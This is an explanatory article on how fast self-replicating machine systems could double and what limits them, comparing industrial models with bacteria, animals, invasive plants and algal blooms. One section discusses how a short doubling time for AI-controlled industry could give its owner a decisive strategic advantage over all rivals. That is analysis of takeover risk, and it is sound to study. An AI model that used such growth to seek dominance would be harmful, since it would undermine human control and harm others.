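# Growth rates and resource limits of self-replicating machine systems

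## How doubling works and what can stop it

A self-replicating machine system is a set of machines that can make all, or nearly all, of its own machines. Its capacity can grow in proportion to what already exists because its output can go into more factories, whereas an ordinary factory makes its product at a steady pace until it wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presented a NASA team's plan for a 100-ton factory that would copy itself on the Moon. More recently, economists and AI researchers have asked whether robots under AI control could turn a whole industrial economy into such a system, since workers are the one input that today's factories cannot make. They disagree about how fast it could double, what would slow it, and whether fast doubling would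 give its owner power over everyone else.

A replicator is a system, living or built, that makes working copies of itself from the material and energy around it. Its doubling time means little unless one knows what it had to start from. The NASA team considered a robot that only has to insert a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. It can "reproduce" in seconds, but only because the copy was almost complete at the start. At the other extreme, no machine can create a copy of itself out of nothing, but neither can a human being, as the mathematician John Kemeny pointed out in 1955.

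### The arithmetic

Suppose each replicator in a population produces new ones at a constant rate r. The population as a whole then grows by rN per unit of time, and after a time t it has reached

N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

where N₀ is the starting number and e is about 2.718. The constant r is the growth rate, the fractional increase per unit of time under continuous compounding. Setting N(t) equal to 2N₀ gives the doubling time, which is 0.693/r. An economy with r = 0.03 a year doubles in 23 years; one with r = 0.693 a year doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply a population by about a thousand, twenty by a million and thirty by a billion.

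In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote an example from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that shows how much doubling differs from ordinary production. Drexler imagined a molecular machine of a billion atoms that can place a million atoms a second, and so copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours.

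Bacteria already grow by doubling. Suppose a bacterium weighs a picogram (a trillionth of a gram) and divides every 20 minutes. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10³⁹ times as much, which is roughly 2¹³², so the colony would match the Earth's mass after 132 doublings, or 44 hours. At 22 hours it would weigh only about 74 tonnes, and it would gain half its final mass in the last 20 minutes. No colony has ever come close, because colonies run out of food or room or poison themselves first. For any replicator, it is therefore useful to ask which limit will stop its growth, and when.

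A factory that makes its own mass in a year may double in less than a year, depending on when the new equipment starts work. If each piece starts work immediately, the growth rate r is 1 a year and the doubling time is 0.69 years, a little over eight months. If each copy stands idle until it is complete, the population doubles once a year. Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate both cases for the lunar factory. After nine years, the slower scheme gives 512 factories, and the faster one, in which finished units help to build the next, gives 12,367.

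### The logistic curve

The simplest way to put a ceiling on growth is to let the growth rate fall as the population fills its surroundings:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When N reaches half of K, the growth rate per machine has dropped to half of r, and at K growth stops. The graph of N against time is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. N takes about 6.3 of the original doubling times to rise from a tenth of K to nine-tenths.

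A population's growth rate stays above 90 per cent of r until the population reaches a tenth of its ceiling, K, so its early growth looks almost the same whether the ceiling is near or a thousand times higher. Raising the ceiling doesn't prolong growth for long, because a thousandfold increase in K allows only about ten more doublings.

The logistic curve assumes that crowding affects every member equally, which may not hold for factories on the ground. Freitas and Gilbreath report a geometric argument that identical units packed on a plane can double only until neighbours enclose them. After that, growth is surface-limited: only the units at the rim can add more, and the total rises with the square of time. The NASA team thought that roads and supply channels into the interior could postpone this stage.

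### Limits on the rate and limits on the size

Some obstacles slow a self-replicating system from its first copy, while others have no effect until the system is enormous. People often confuse the two when arguing about replication.

Energy limits the growth rate. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day. Its payback time is ten days, so an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow at a rate above 0.1 a day, or double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limits growth. Processing time also limits the rate. Drexler's machine needs at least 1,000 seconds to copy itself because it has a billion atoms to place.

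Construction lag, the delay between committing resources to new equipment and that equipment starting to produce, also slows growth. A plant that takes a time L to build effectively uses e^(rL) times the resources put into it, because those resources could have been multiplying elsewhere at the growth rate r. With a one-year lag, this factor is 2 for a system that doubles yearly. It is 4,096 for one that would otherwise double monthly, so no system can double monthly if its plants take a year to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes lags in a model built on input-output tables, the national accounts of what each industry buys from every other. In that model, a two-year lag on buildings cuts the growth rate of a fully automated American economy from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to seventeen.

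Removing the tightest of these limits usually leaves another that is almost as tight. In a variant of the same model, making energy free for every industry raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel become the bottleneck.

Ore, land and heat limit the final size. Binder's proposed solar power system would need about 884 million tonnes of copper to supply a petawatt, roughly 55 times present world power, and known copper reserves are 980 million tonnes. Covering all land with panels would give about 6 petawatts, or about 330 times present power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a much higher figure, a 3,000-fold increase from solar power on Earth. A 330-fold increase takes a little over eight doublings and a 3,000-fold increase takes between eleven and twelve, so for a system that doubles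 every year, the estimates differ by about three years. Heat sets a similar limit, since nearly all the power that industry uses ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate away.

Faster growth also means reaching any such limit sooner. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* argues that the time until energy runs out is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a rise from 3 to 15 per cent a year cuts that time to about a fifth.

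A limit on size can slow growth before the system reaches it. Miners take the best ore first, and poorer deposits need more machinery for each tonne of metal. In Binder's model, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.70 a year if all mining and drilling needs twice the capital, and to 0.17 if it needs twenty times as much. Most of that drop comes from oil and gas, with metals contributing far less.

### Closure and imported parts

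All of this assumes that the replicator can make everything it consists of. Closure is the share of its materials, parts, energy and information that a system can supply for itself. A system with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it gathers them without outside help. The NASA team asked whether a design can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that passes the first two tests but works slowly could still take a century to double.

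Full closure is possible in principle. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's observation that the factories of the United States, taken together, plainly can produce more factories, though with the help of human workers. A smaller system is hard to close because each gap takes a new machine to fill, and that machine has parts of its own. If each part requires half a new part on average, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 and stops, but if each requires one or more, the list never stops growing.

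Early studies of manufacturing in space thought 90 to 96 per cent closure attainable for particular products. The rest would be imported parts, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which a partly closed system must receive from outside. Ninety-six per cent sounds nearly finished. Here is what it means for a 100-tonne factory that keeps doubling, with 99 per cent beside it for comparison:

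| Doublings | Total mass | Imports so far at 96% closure | Imports so far at 99% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 5 | 3,200 tonnes | 124 tonnes | 31 tonnes |
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 1,023 tonnes |
| 20 | 105 million tonnes | 4.2 million tonnes | 1.0 million tonnes |

If outside suppliers can deliver 1,000 tonnes of these parts a year, a system with 96 per cent closure can build at most 25,000 tonnes of new factory a year. A system that doubles every year reaches this ceiling after about eight doublings. From then on it adds 25,000 tonnes each year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it two, and the one after that four. If the suppliers themselves expand by 3 per cent a year, the factory's growth eventually settles at 3 per cent too. Halving the imported share delays the ceiling by only one doubling, and only full closure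 removes it.

The share of its own mass that a system can make also overstates its self-sufficiency, because the missing few per cent tend to be the hardest things to make. Friedman noted that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. Some of that equipment comes from suppliers that expand slowly. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts the output of ASML, which makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, at about 65 machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months.

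*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to support a more optimistic view. It supposes that humans must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen can move to the remaining tasks, so production could grow twenty-fold before it runs short of people, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, so at Binder's pace of about one doubling a year, the engineers would have some four years. Whether that is enough depends on which tasks remain.

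### What a short doubling time might be worth

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, even when they have technology of their own and respond. The term comes from "decisive strategic advantage", which Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether a lead is decisive always depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

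A head start matters more when doubling time is shorter. If two sides start at the same size and grow at the same rate, the one that starts earlier stays ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the head start divided by the doubling time. In Binder's example, a two-year lead with yearly doubling gives the leader four times the production. With monthly doubling, the formula gives a factor of nearly 17 million, but a leader that began at the scale of present world industry would reach size limits first, running out of sunlit land in about a year.

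Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that if doubling times are short, a nation ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) doubts that industry could grow that fast, because nobody can ramp up one advanced product without ramping up all its components, and expects a robot revolution to take decades at best. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) rules out explosive growth because energy use and waste would keep rising against tightening physical constraints. But a limit on total energy use doesn't determine how fast an economy could reach it, so this second objection needs figures for how much further energy use could rise.

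### The evidence available

Nobody has built a machine system that makes all its own parts from raw materials, so the evidence is indirect. Living things show that matter can copy itself very quickly under conditions biologists can specify, and records of invasions and algal blooms show what stops this growth outside the laboratory. Neither proves that a system able to make steel and microchips could copy itself as quickly. The theory of self-copying machines establishes whether such machines are logically possible and how accurate the copying has to be. Prototypes show how much closure engineers have reached, and design studies give their estimates of how much they could reach.

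Data on refining and energy payback give a minimum doubling time for a given technology. Industrial history shows the growth rates that real organisations achieved while dealing with permits, strikes and shortages. Economic models such as Binder's compute the fastest growth that known production methods would allow if machines did all the work. A note introducing a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, accepts that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but says they show "very little about its likelihood". The basic version of Binder's model also holds technology fixed, and better machines could shorten the doubling time a good deal. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* criticises the fact that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long advanced AI would take to develop particular technologies, or what resources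 it would need.

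## The fastest doubling times of living organisms

*Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from salt-marsh mud, can double in under ten minutes. *Pseudomonas natriegens, a marine bacterium* (Eagon, 1962), which uses the species' old name, reports a doubling time of 9.8 minutes at 37°C in a broth of brain and heart extract with added sea salt. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives 9.4 minutes, the shortest for any bacterium that doesn't cause disease. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, times under ten minutes occur mainly in rich broths and only for short stretches of growth.

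| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* (bacterium) | 9.4–9.8 minutes | Rich broth with sea salt, 37°C |
| *E. coli* (gut bacterium) | 21 minutes | Favourable laboratory conditions |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 (cyanobacterium) | 1.5 hours | Minerals, strong light, 5% carbon dioxide, 42°C |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* (bacterium) | 20–30 hours | Favourable laboratory conditions |
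| Fruit fly | About 1 day | Calculated from best-case egg-laying at 29°C |
| Duckweeds (small floating plants) | 1.3–4.5 days | Light and minerals, standard conditions |
| Two-spotted ladybird | 1.9–2.1 days | Moth eggs or live insects |
| House fly | 3.7–5.9 days | Populations collected from five dairies |
| Rat | About 6 weeks | "Good conditions"; a textbook figure |

The *E. coli* figure comes from Pugatch and Bar-on (2018), *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate*, and the tuberculosis figure comes from *Evolution of Translational Machinery in Fast- and Slow-Growing Bacteria*. Small organisms don't always reproduce quickly, and some microbes in nature double only about once a year.

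Cyanobacteria live on light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reported a doubling time of 1.9 hours for the strain in the table, about as fast as yeast growing on sugar. *Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins* reported 1.5 hours under brighter light. The 1.5-hour doubling time required light nearly as bright as full midday sun and a gas supply with more than 100 times the carbon dioxide concentration of ordinary air. A close relative takes at least 4.9 hours to double.

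*Relative in vitro growth rates of duckweeds (Lemnaceae)* (Ziegler, Adelmann and colleagues, 2015) compared 39 duckweed clones from 13 species. *DNA barcoding and biomass accumulation rates of native Iranian duckweed species* surveyed 40 strains and found growth rates of 0.094 to 0.472 a day by fresh weight, which means doubling times of 1.5 to 7.4 days.

Biologists usually calculate an animal's doubling time from a life table, which records the share of females still alive at each age x (lₓ) and the number of daughters each bears at that age (mₓ). The growth rate r is the number that makes the sum of e^(−rx)lₓmₓ over all ages equal to 1. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* uses this method for house flies from Saudi dairies, and *Two-Spotted Ladybeetle Adalia bipunctata L.* uses it for ladybirds on three diets.

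The fruit-fly and rat figures, both from Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought), are weaker. *The Industrial Explosion* assumes that fruit flies take seven days from egg to adult and then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If half the eggs are female and no fly dies, the life-table equation gives a doubling time of a little over one day, so the arithmetic holds. But real populations have deaths, and the measured insects in the table take two to six days to double. The rat figure is cited to an Indian school textbook. As a rough check, if a female has her first litter at three months and then bears four daughters every five weeks, again with no deaths, the population would double in about a month, so six weeks is believable for well-fed rats with some losses.

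### Why bacteria cannot double faster

Cells build proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that string amino acids together following instructions copied from DNA. Ribosomes are partly protein, so existing ribosomes have to make the protein for new ones. Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* that this sets a hard limit on how fast a bacterium can grow.

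The proteins of one *E. coli* ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome working at full speed adds about 17 a second. It therefore needs about 440 seconds, or 7.4 minutes, to make the protein for one more ribosome. Call this time T. If a cell has R ribosomes and a share φ of them work on ribosomal protein, they produce φR/T new ribosomes a minute. The growth rate is then

r = φ/T

and the doubling time is 0.693T/φ. If the cell made nothing except ribosomes, φ would be 1 and it would double in 5.1 minutes.

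Belliveau and colleagues give the limit as about seven minutes, which is T without the factor of 0.693. The factor appears because new ribosomes start working before the whole stock has doubled, as *A Minimalistic Resource Allocation Model to Explain Ubiquitous Increase in Protein Expression* points out. The two schedules for the lunar factory differ for the same reason. Cells are close to the faster schedule, because 54 ribosomes can each make one of the 54 proteins in a new ribosome and finish the set in about eight seconds. Estimates of T also vary with the assumed speed of the ribosome. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* uses 21 amino acids a second and gets six minutes.

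Real cells have other proteins to make. Pugatch and Bar-on use a measured value of 0.285 for φ in fast-growing *E. coli*, which gives a doubling time of about 18 minutes. The observed time is 21. They attribute the difference to assembly, since the finished proteins still have to fold together with RNA into a working ribosome. If assembly takes a time τ, the growth rate becomes

r = (φ/T)e^(−rτ)

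Construction lag slows a factory's growth in the same way. With τ at six minutes, the formula gives a doubling time of just under 22 minutes. Pugatch and Bar-on inferred that value of τ by fitting a similar but more detailed model to the observed growth rate, so the close match is not independent confirmation. Their estimate is three times the usual one. If it is right, even a cell that made only ribosomes would need 8.4 minutes to double.

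*V. natriegens* comes close to that. If its ribosomes were as large and as fast as those of *E. coli*, 54 per cent of them would have to be making ribosomal protein even if assembly were instant. If assembly took six minutes, the share would be about 84 per cent, leaving too few to make the cell's other proteins. Its ribosomes therefore probably work faster than those of *E. coli*, assemble faster, or both.

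Pugatch and Bar-on also explain why a replicator cannot double faster simply by having more machines. An ordinary manufacturer can raise output by shortening the slowest chain of steps, running several production lines at once, or starting the next item before the last is finished. Extra lines don't shorten a replicator's doubling time, because twice as many machines make twice as many copies, but the larger population needs twice as many copies to double. The other two methods do shorten it, and cells use overlapping production heavily, with ribosomes starting on the next set of proteins while the previous set is still assembling.

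### Other steps close to their limits

Belliveau and colleagues checked whether anything else might limit the growth of *E. coli* first. They estimated how many copies of each kind of protein a cell needs to double in a given time, and compared the estimates with measured protein counts at 36 growth rates. For most processes, the cell has roughly as much protein as it needs, with little to spare. It can easily fix a shortage of most enzymes, though, by making more of them.

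A cell that doubles in 83 minutes needs about 2,000 sugar transporters, which would fill about 1 per cent of its inner membrane, so sugar uptake is far from limiting its growth. Energy supply doesn't limit growth either. Joining amino acids uses about 80 per cent of the cell's energy budget, but a membrane packed with energy-producing proteins could supply roughly ten times the total demand.

RNA production comes closer to limiting growth. RNA makes up about two-thirds of a ribosome's mass, and each set of ribosomal RNA genes can produce enough for about one ribosome per second. *E. coli* has seven sets per chromosome and has to run them near full speed once it doubles in less than about 40 minutes. According to *Is faster always better?*, *V. natriegens* has at least 13 sets, which may partly explain why it grows so fast. Its metabolism doesn't seem to be the reason, since the two species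 grew at nearly the same rate when *Vibrio natriegens genome‐scale modeling reveals insights into halophilic adaptations and resource allocation* simulated them with the same sugar intake.

*E. coli* can divide every 21 minutes, even though it takes about 70 minutes from starting to copy its chromosome to dividing. It starts new rounds of copying before earlier ones finish, so a newborn cell already contains partly copied chromosomes for its descendants. The overlap also gives the cell extra copies of its ribosomal RNA genes, which lie near the point where copying starts.

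Mäkelä, Papagiannakis and colleagues (2024), in *Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli*, tested how cells grow when their DNA doesn't increase with their size. They blocked DNA copying in one group of cells, which kept growing but had only one chromosome. In another group they blocked only cell division, so the cells grew long and had several chromosomes. At the same size, the cells with one chromosome grew more slowly. They had just as much ribosomal protein, but fewer of their ribosomes were active. The researchers traced the slowdown to a shortage of DNA to transcribe, which left the ribosomes with too little mRNA to translate.

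### Why larger organisms are slower

A cell takes in food through its surface but has to feed its whole volume. If it doubles in width, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each gram gets half the supply. Based on energy figures from Belliveau and colleagues, a spherical bacterium that doubles every 83 minutes would run out of membrane for energy production at roughly 9 to 18 micrometres across, compared with a width of about one micrometre for *E. coli*. The range depends on how much of the membrane the energy-producing proteins can fill.

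If surface area alone limited growth, doubling time would rise with the cube root of body mass. A 300-gram rat would then take 2.7 years to double, compared with 21 minutes for *E. coli*, which weighs about a picogram. Rats double far faster because their lungs, guts and blood vessels pack a lot of exchange surface into the body. Biologists find that generation time across many species rises roughly with the fourth root of mass. If doubling time follows the same rule, it should be about two months for the rat and two and a half days for a one-milligram fruit fly. These predictions are about 1.4 times the table's figure for the rat and about two and a half times its figure for the fruit fly, so the rule is only a rough guide. The tuberculosis bacterium, for example, doubles much more slowly than its size would suggest.

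Animals also have to grow up before they can reproduce, and the time this takes affects their doubling time more than the number of young they have. In the fastest house-fly population, each fly left about 89 offspring and a generation took 24 days. Multiplying 89-fold takes about six and a half doublings, so the population doubled every 3.7 days. Twice as many offspring would shorten that only to 3.2 days, whereas a generation half as long would halve it. For machines, too, cutting the time before a new unit makes its first copy speeds growth more than raising the number of copies it eventually makes.

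### What this suggests about machines

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast self-replicating industry might eventually grow. They exclude bacteria as too simple, because a useful replicator must be able to build everything in a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and act on what they sense, yet their populations still double in days. Rats, the more cautious comparison, are stronger and more capable than flies. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable bound on how fast machine populations could ever double. Their separate economic estimate for the first self-replicating robots is much slower.

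Living organisms show that a system with sensors, moving parts and a controller can copy itself in days, so complexity alone doesn't force a replicator to take years. Organisms also spend much of their effort finding mates, fighting disease and surviving bad seasons. A machine in a protected site could skip these tasks, and nothing in biology rules out one that doubles faster than a rat.

Food is a serious weakness in the analogy, however. *V. natriegens* reaches its record doubling times in broth that supplies ready-made amino acids, and animals eat other organisms chemically much like themselves. A rat can't make about half of the twenty amino acids in its proteins. In factory terms, it has incomplete closure and imports parts, and its six-week doubling time excludes the work plants did to make those amino acids.

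Cyanobacteria and duckweeds are a fairer comparison with self-replicating machines because they make their own food from light, carbon dioxide, water and minerals. The fastest cyanobacterium doubles in 90 minutes, which is about ten times as long as *V. natriegens* takes and about four times as long as *E. coli*. That cyanobacterium and a duckweed that doubles in two days both still grow hundreds of times faster than the automated economy in Binder's model, which doubles yearly.

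The choice of materials might keep industrial systems from doubling as fast as these organisms. All the organisms build themselves mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, in water, at temperatures below 45°C. Their raw materials arrive as gases or already dissolved, and a cell can select the molecules it needs at its surface. An industrial system has to dig up rock, crush it and separate the useful elements, often in furnaces. No organism in the table makes structural metal, high-voltage conductors or machine tools, so their doubling times can't be used to estimate how long those steps take. An engineer could avoid some of these steps by building machines from carbon-based materials, but the machines would still have to produce steel and copper wire for other users, or produce substitutes.

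Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge part of this problem, noting that fruit flies are physically weak and have no equivalent of a programming language, so nobody can instruct a swarm of them to build a turbine. They suggest that machine replicators could multiply first and then switch to making more complex equipment, either through built-in rules or on instructions from AI. That switch would also take time. If a population doubles in three days but needs a year to build a steelworks, steelmaking capacity won't double in three days.

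The effect of size on doubling time is harder to judge. Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to make machines ever smaller, because small things are quicker to build. Extrapolating the fourth-root rule from the rat to a 100-tonne factory gives a doubling time of nearly three years. But that rule describes bodies, which have to feed every part through internal vessels, while a factory can spread out flat with a road to every building. Surface area can also limit small machines. Bacteria grow fastest when they float apart in a stirred liquid that brings food and carries away waste and heat. Tiny replicators packed into a thick heap would have to share its outer surface, and would lose much of the advantage of being small.

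## Invasions, blooms and growth at the edge

Water hyacinth, a floating plant from South America, can double in a week. In a tank study on UC Weed Science, a University of California site, its highest growth rate across four water temperatures was 0.099 a day, which is a doubling time of 7.0 days. The plant did not grow nearly that fast for long on Lake Victoria in East Africa, where it spread over thousands of hectares in the 1990s and then almost vanished.

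Satellite measurements from Dartmouth show that the plant covered 271 hectares of Winam Gulf, the Kenyan arm of the lake, in October 1994 and 317 in February 1996, a doubling time of about six years. It then grew from 437 hectares in April 1997 to 8,505 in March 1998, doubling about every 75 days. This faster rate is rough because the April image left out 40 per cent of the gulf, so the plant may have started from a larger area, and because wind pushes floating mats from one part of the lake to another. The area peaked at 17,218 hectares in November 1998 and had fallen to 532 by February 2000.

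At its greatest extent, water hyacinth covered at least 17,374 hectares of Lake Victoria, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the surface, so lack of space did not stop its growth (Albright, Moorhouse and McNabb, 2004, *The rise and fall of water hyacinth in Lake Victoria*). Biologists had released two species of South American weevil from 1995 onwards, whose larvae tunnel into the plant, let in rot and make the mats sink. But the wet, dark El Niño weather of 1997–98 came at about the same time, and some researchers attributed the decline to the lack of light.

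Wilson, Ajuonu and colleagues (2007), in *The decline of water hyacinth on Lake Victoria*, used those researchers' own measurements to argue against them. Even in the dark months, the plant had enough light to grow by 3 to 10 per cent a day. Storms may have hastened the crash by breaking up mats that the weevils had already damaged. Albright and colleagues think both causes played some part, but the timing suggests that the weevils mattered more. The hyacinth was spreading again in late 1998, after El Niño, and its lasting decline began only in 1999.

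The water hyacinth later came back. Gichuki, Omondi and colleagues (2012), in *Water Hyacinth Eichhornia crassipes (Mart.) Solms-Laubach Dynamics and Succession*, describe how hippo grass, a native plant, overran it in the gulf in 2008. Hippo grass uses the hyacinth as a raft, feeds on its decaying remains and grows three times as tall, so its shade kills the hyacinth. Once the hippo grass has used up the nutrients in the raft, it dies and sinks too. A few surviving hyacinths then float away and start new mats.

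### Blooms at sea

The seaweed *Sargassum* has formed a belt across the tropical Atlantic most years since 2011. *Microbial community dynamics mediate rapid biomass loss and phosphorus recycling* (Velázquez-Ochoa, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical growth rate as 0.04 to 0.06 a day, a doubling every 12 to 17 days. The belt as a whole grows much more slowly. CBS News' *Record-breaking amounts of sargassum seaweed could be coming to South Florida* (2026) reported more than 10 million tonnes for February 2026, and the University of South Florida's *Outlook of 2026 Sargassum blooms* (2026) shows 33.6 million for June, a doubling about every ten weeks. At 0.05 a day, the seaweed would have multiplied 400-fold in those four months, to about four billion tonnes, so losses must have cancelled about four-fifths of the new growth.

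Velázquez-Ochoa and colleagues saw such losses when they kept young pieces of seaweed in tanks for 12 days, in either nutrient-poor ocean water or richer lagoon water. The pieces lengthened at similar rates in both, but some of those in ocean water shed so much tissue that the group showed no measurable net growth. In later experiments, the warmest and richest water produced the fastest growth and the heaviest losses.

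The record mass of Sargassum is 38 million tonnes, reached in July 2025. The University of South Florida's *Outlook of 2025 Sargassum blooms* (2025) reports that losses in the tropical Atlantic already exceeded growth by then. In 2026 the total fell to 25.5 million tonnes in July and to 12.5 million a month later, the university reported at the end of August. Lack of space had little to do with these declines, since the university's maps use their darkest red for places where the seaweed covers just 0.4 per cent of the water.

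Phosphorus is a better candidate for the limit. Jung, Duprey and colleagues (2025), in *Equatorial upwelling of phosphorus drives Atlantic N2 fixation and Sargassum blooms*, argue that the belt grows more in years when deep water rich in phosphorus rises near the equator. Bacteria living on the seaweed can take nitrogen from the air, which would leave phosphorus as the limiting nutrient. They used coral cores to reconstruct how much nitrogen such bacteria captured each year, and this amount accounts for about half the variation in the logarithm of *Sargassum* biomass from 2011 to 2021. The evidence is a correlation, and other researchers favour rivers or dust as the source of nutrients. Location clearly matters, though, because the same seaweed was disappearing from its former habitat further north while the belt was setting records, as *Dramatic decline of Sargassum in the north Sargasso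 Sea since 2015* reports.

An animal invader can destroy its own food supply. Ships' ballast water carried the American comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi* into the Black Sea in the early 1980s. An adult can release thousands of eggs a day, and by 1989 there was more than a kilogram of comb jelly under each square metre of sea. The population then fell about fivefold in three years, according to *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*. Hunger probably caused the decline. In one bay on the north-eastern coast, *Long-term studies reveal major environmental factors driving zooplankton dynamics and periodicities* found that the small drifting animals *Mnemiopsis* eats had dropped from 48 milligrams per cubic metre to about 2. Its specialist predator, the comb jelly *Beroe*, arrived only in 1997, too late to have caused that first decline.

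*Mnemiopsis* fell sharply again in 1999, after *Beroe* had spread. Shiganova, Legendre and colleagues (2014) identify temperature, food and wind as the main factors behind year-to-year changes in its numbers, so predation was not the only influence even then. Food shortages can affect a bloom quickly. In daily samples from a 2008 bloom in Kiel Fjord, Germany, the comb jellies peaked seven days after their main prey. *Cannibalism makes invasive comb jelly, Mnemiopsis leidyi, resilient to unfavourable conditions* reports that the larvae then collapsed along with the prey, while the adults, which were eating the larvae, kept increasing in number.

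Viruses end some blooms faster still. *Emiliania huxleyi* is a single-celled alga with chalky plates, and its blooms can turn more than 100,000 square kilometres of ocean milky. It divides about once a day at best. In 2002 Castberg and colleagues described a virus that bursts an infected cell in about half a day and releases 400 to 1,000 copies of itself. If only one copy in fifty infects a new host, the virus still multiplies 8 to 20 times in each round, before the alga can double. Viruses also reach new hosts more easily when cells are close together, so infection spreads faster in denser blooms.

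### Failed introductions and slow starts

These cases are famous because the invaders succeeded. Williamson and Fitter, in *The varying success of invaders* (1996), estimated that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. The rule is loose, and Jeschke and Strayer found in 2005 that around half of the vertebrates that people moved between Europe and North America established themselves, and about half of those then spread. Even so, an estimate of a typical newcomer's growth rate based on water hyacinth would be far too high, since the typical newcomer dies out.

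Many successful invaders also go a long time without spreading much. Kowarik's 1995 study of trees and shrubs introduced to Brandenburg, Germany, found an average of 147 years between first planting and first spread. Water hyacinth grew on plantations upstream of Lake Victoria from at least the 1940s, but Gichuki and colleagues say it became a nuisance there only by the 1980s. It reached the lake in 1989, and *Indicators for an invasive species* (Kateregga 2007) dates its massive growth to 1992–93.

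Part of any lag occurs because nobody notices the early doublings, but this can't explain a lag of forty years. A single hyacinth covering a tenth of a square metre, and doubling weekly, would cover 300 hectares in six months. For most of those decades the plant's net growth rate must have been close to zero, perhaps because it had not yet reached water with enough nutrients. Other invaders start to spread only after the climate changes, a mate arrives, or a mutation suits them to the new place.

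A new machine system could also have a lag before it grows. If a seed factory is designed to copy itself in a year but breaks down as fast as it builds, its net growth rate is zero until engineers find and fix the fault. Many introduced species fail because only a few individuals arrive, in the wrong place. Engineers can choose a site with the right ore and climate, start with more than one factory, and send another if the first fails.

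### Which limits came first

Losses slowed the seaweed's growth from the beginning. Shortages of food or nutrients came next, within a season for *Sargassum* and within a few years for the comb jelly. Among the enemies, the algal virus needs days, the weevils took up to four years to control the hyacinth, and *Beroe* arrived about fifteen years after its prey. None of these populations stopped growing because it had filled the available water.

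The first of these limits, loss of existing stock, appears much milder for machines. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, a system that would otherwise double yearly takes about 14 months instead. *Sargassum* loses a tenth of its mass in a few days. Shortages of inputs affect the two more similarly. A lack of phosphorus limits the seaweed in the same way that a lack of imported parts limits a factory with incomplete closure, because the slowest supply limits growth however plentiful everything else is.

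Enemies are the hardest factor to apply to machines, which have no natural predators. The weevils on Lake Victoria, though, were a deliberate and fairly cheap human response to a fast replicator. That response came late. In four years, a machine system that doubled yearly would have grown sixteen-fold, and its owner could have used some of that growth to protect it.

The main weakness of comparing machine systems to invasive species is that the species don't plan. A comb jelly keeps eating until the food is gone, whereas a builder who foresees a copper shortage can open a mine, redesign the motor or slow down. A biological boom and bust is therefore poor evidence that an industrial system would crash, but better evidence of what happens when nobody acts in time.

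### The speed of a front

So far the question has been how many replicators there are. Where they are matters too, because offspring usually settle near their parents, and the middle of an occupied region fills up while its surroundings are still empty. The statistician Ronald Fisher studied the problem in 1937 for genes spreading through a population, and J. G. Skellam applied the mathematics to whole species in 1951. They added movement to the logistic equation:

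∂N/∂t = rN(1 − N/K) + D∇²N

N is now the density at each place, and the last term describes random movement from crowded places to emptier ones. D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how far the replicators or their offspring move. On a flat surface, it equals the average squared distance from the starting point divided by four times the elapsed time. If D is 100 km² a year, the squared distance after one year averages 400 km², so a typical distance is about 20 km.

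The speed of the front follows from a short argument. Far from the centre there is no crowding yet, so a population released at one point reaches a density at distance x roughly proportional to

e^(rt − x²/4Dt)

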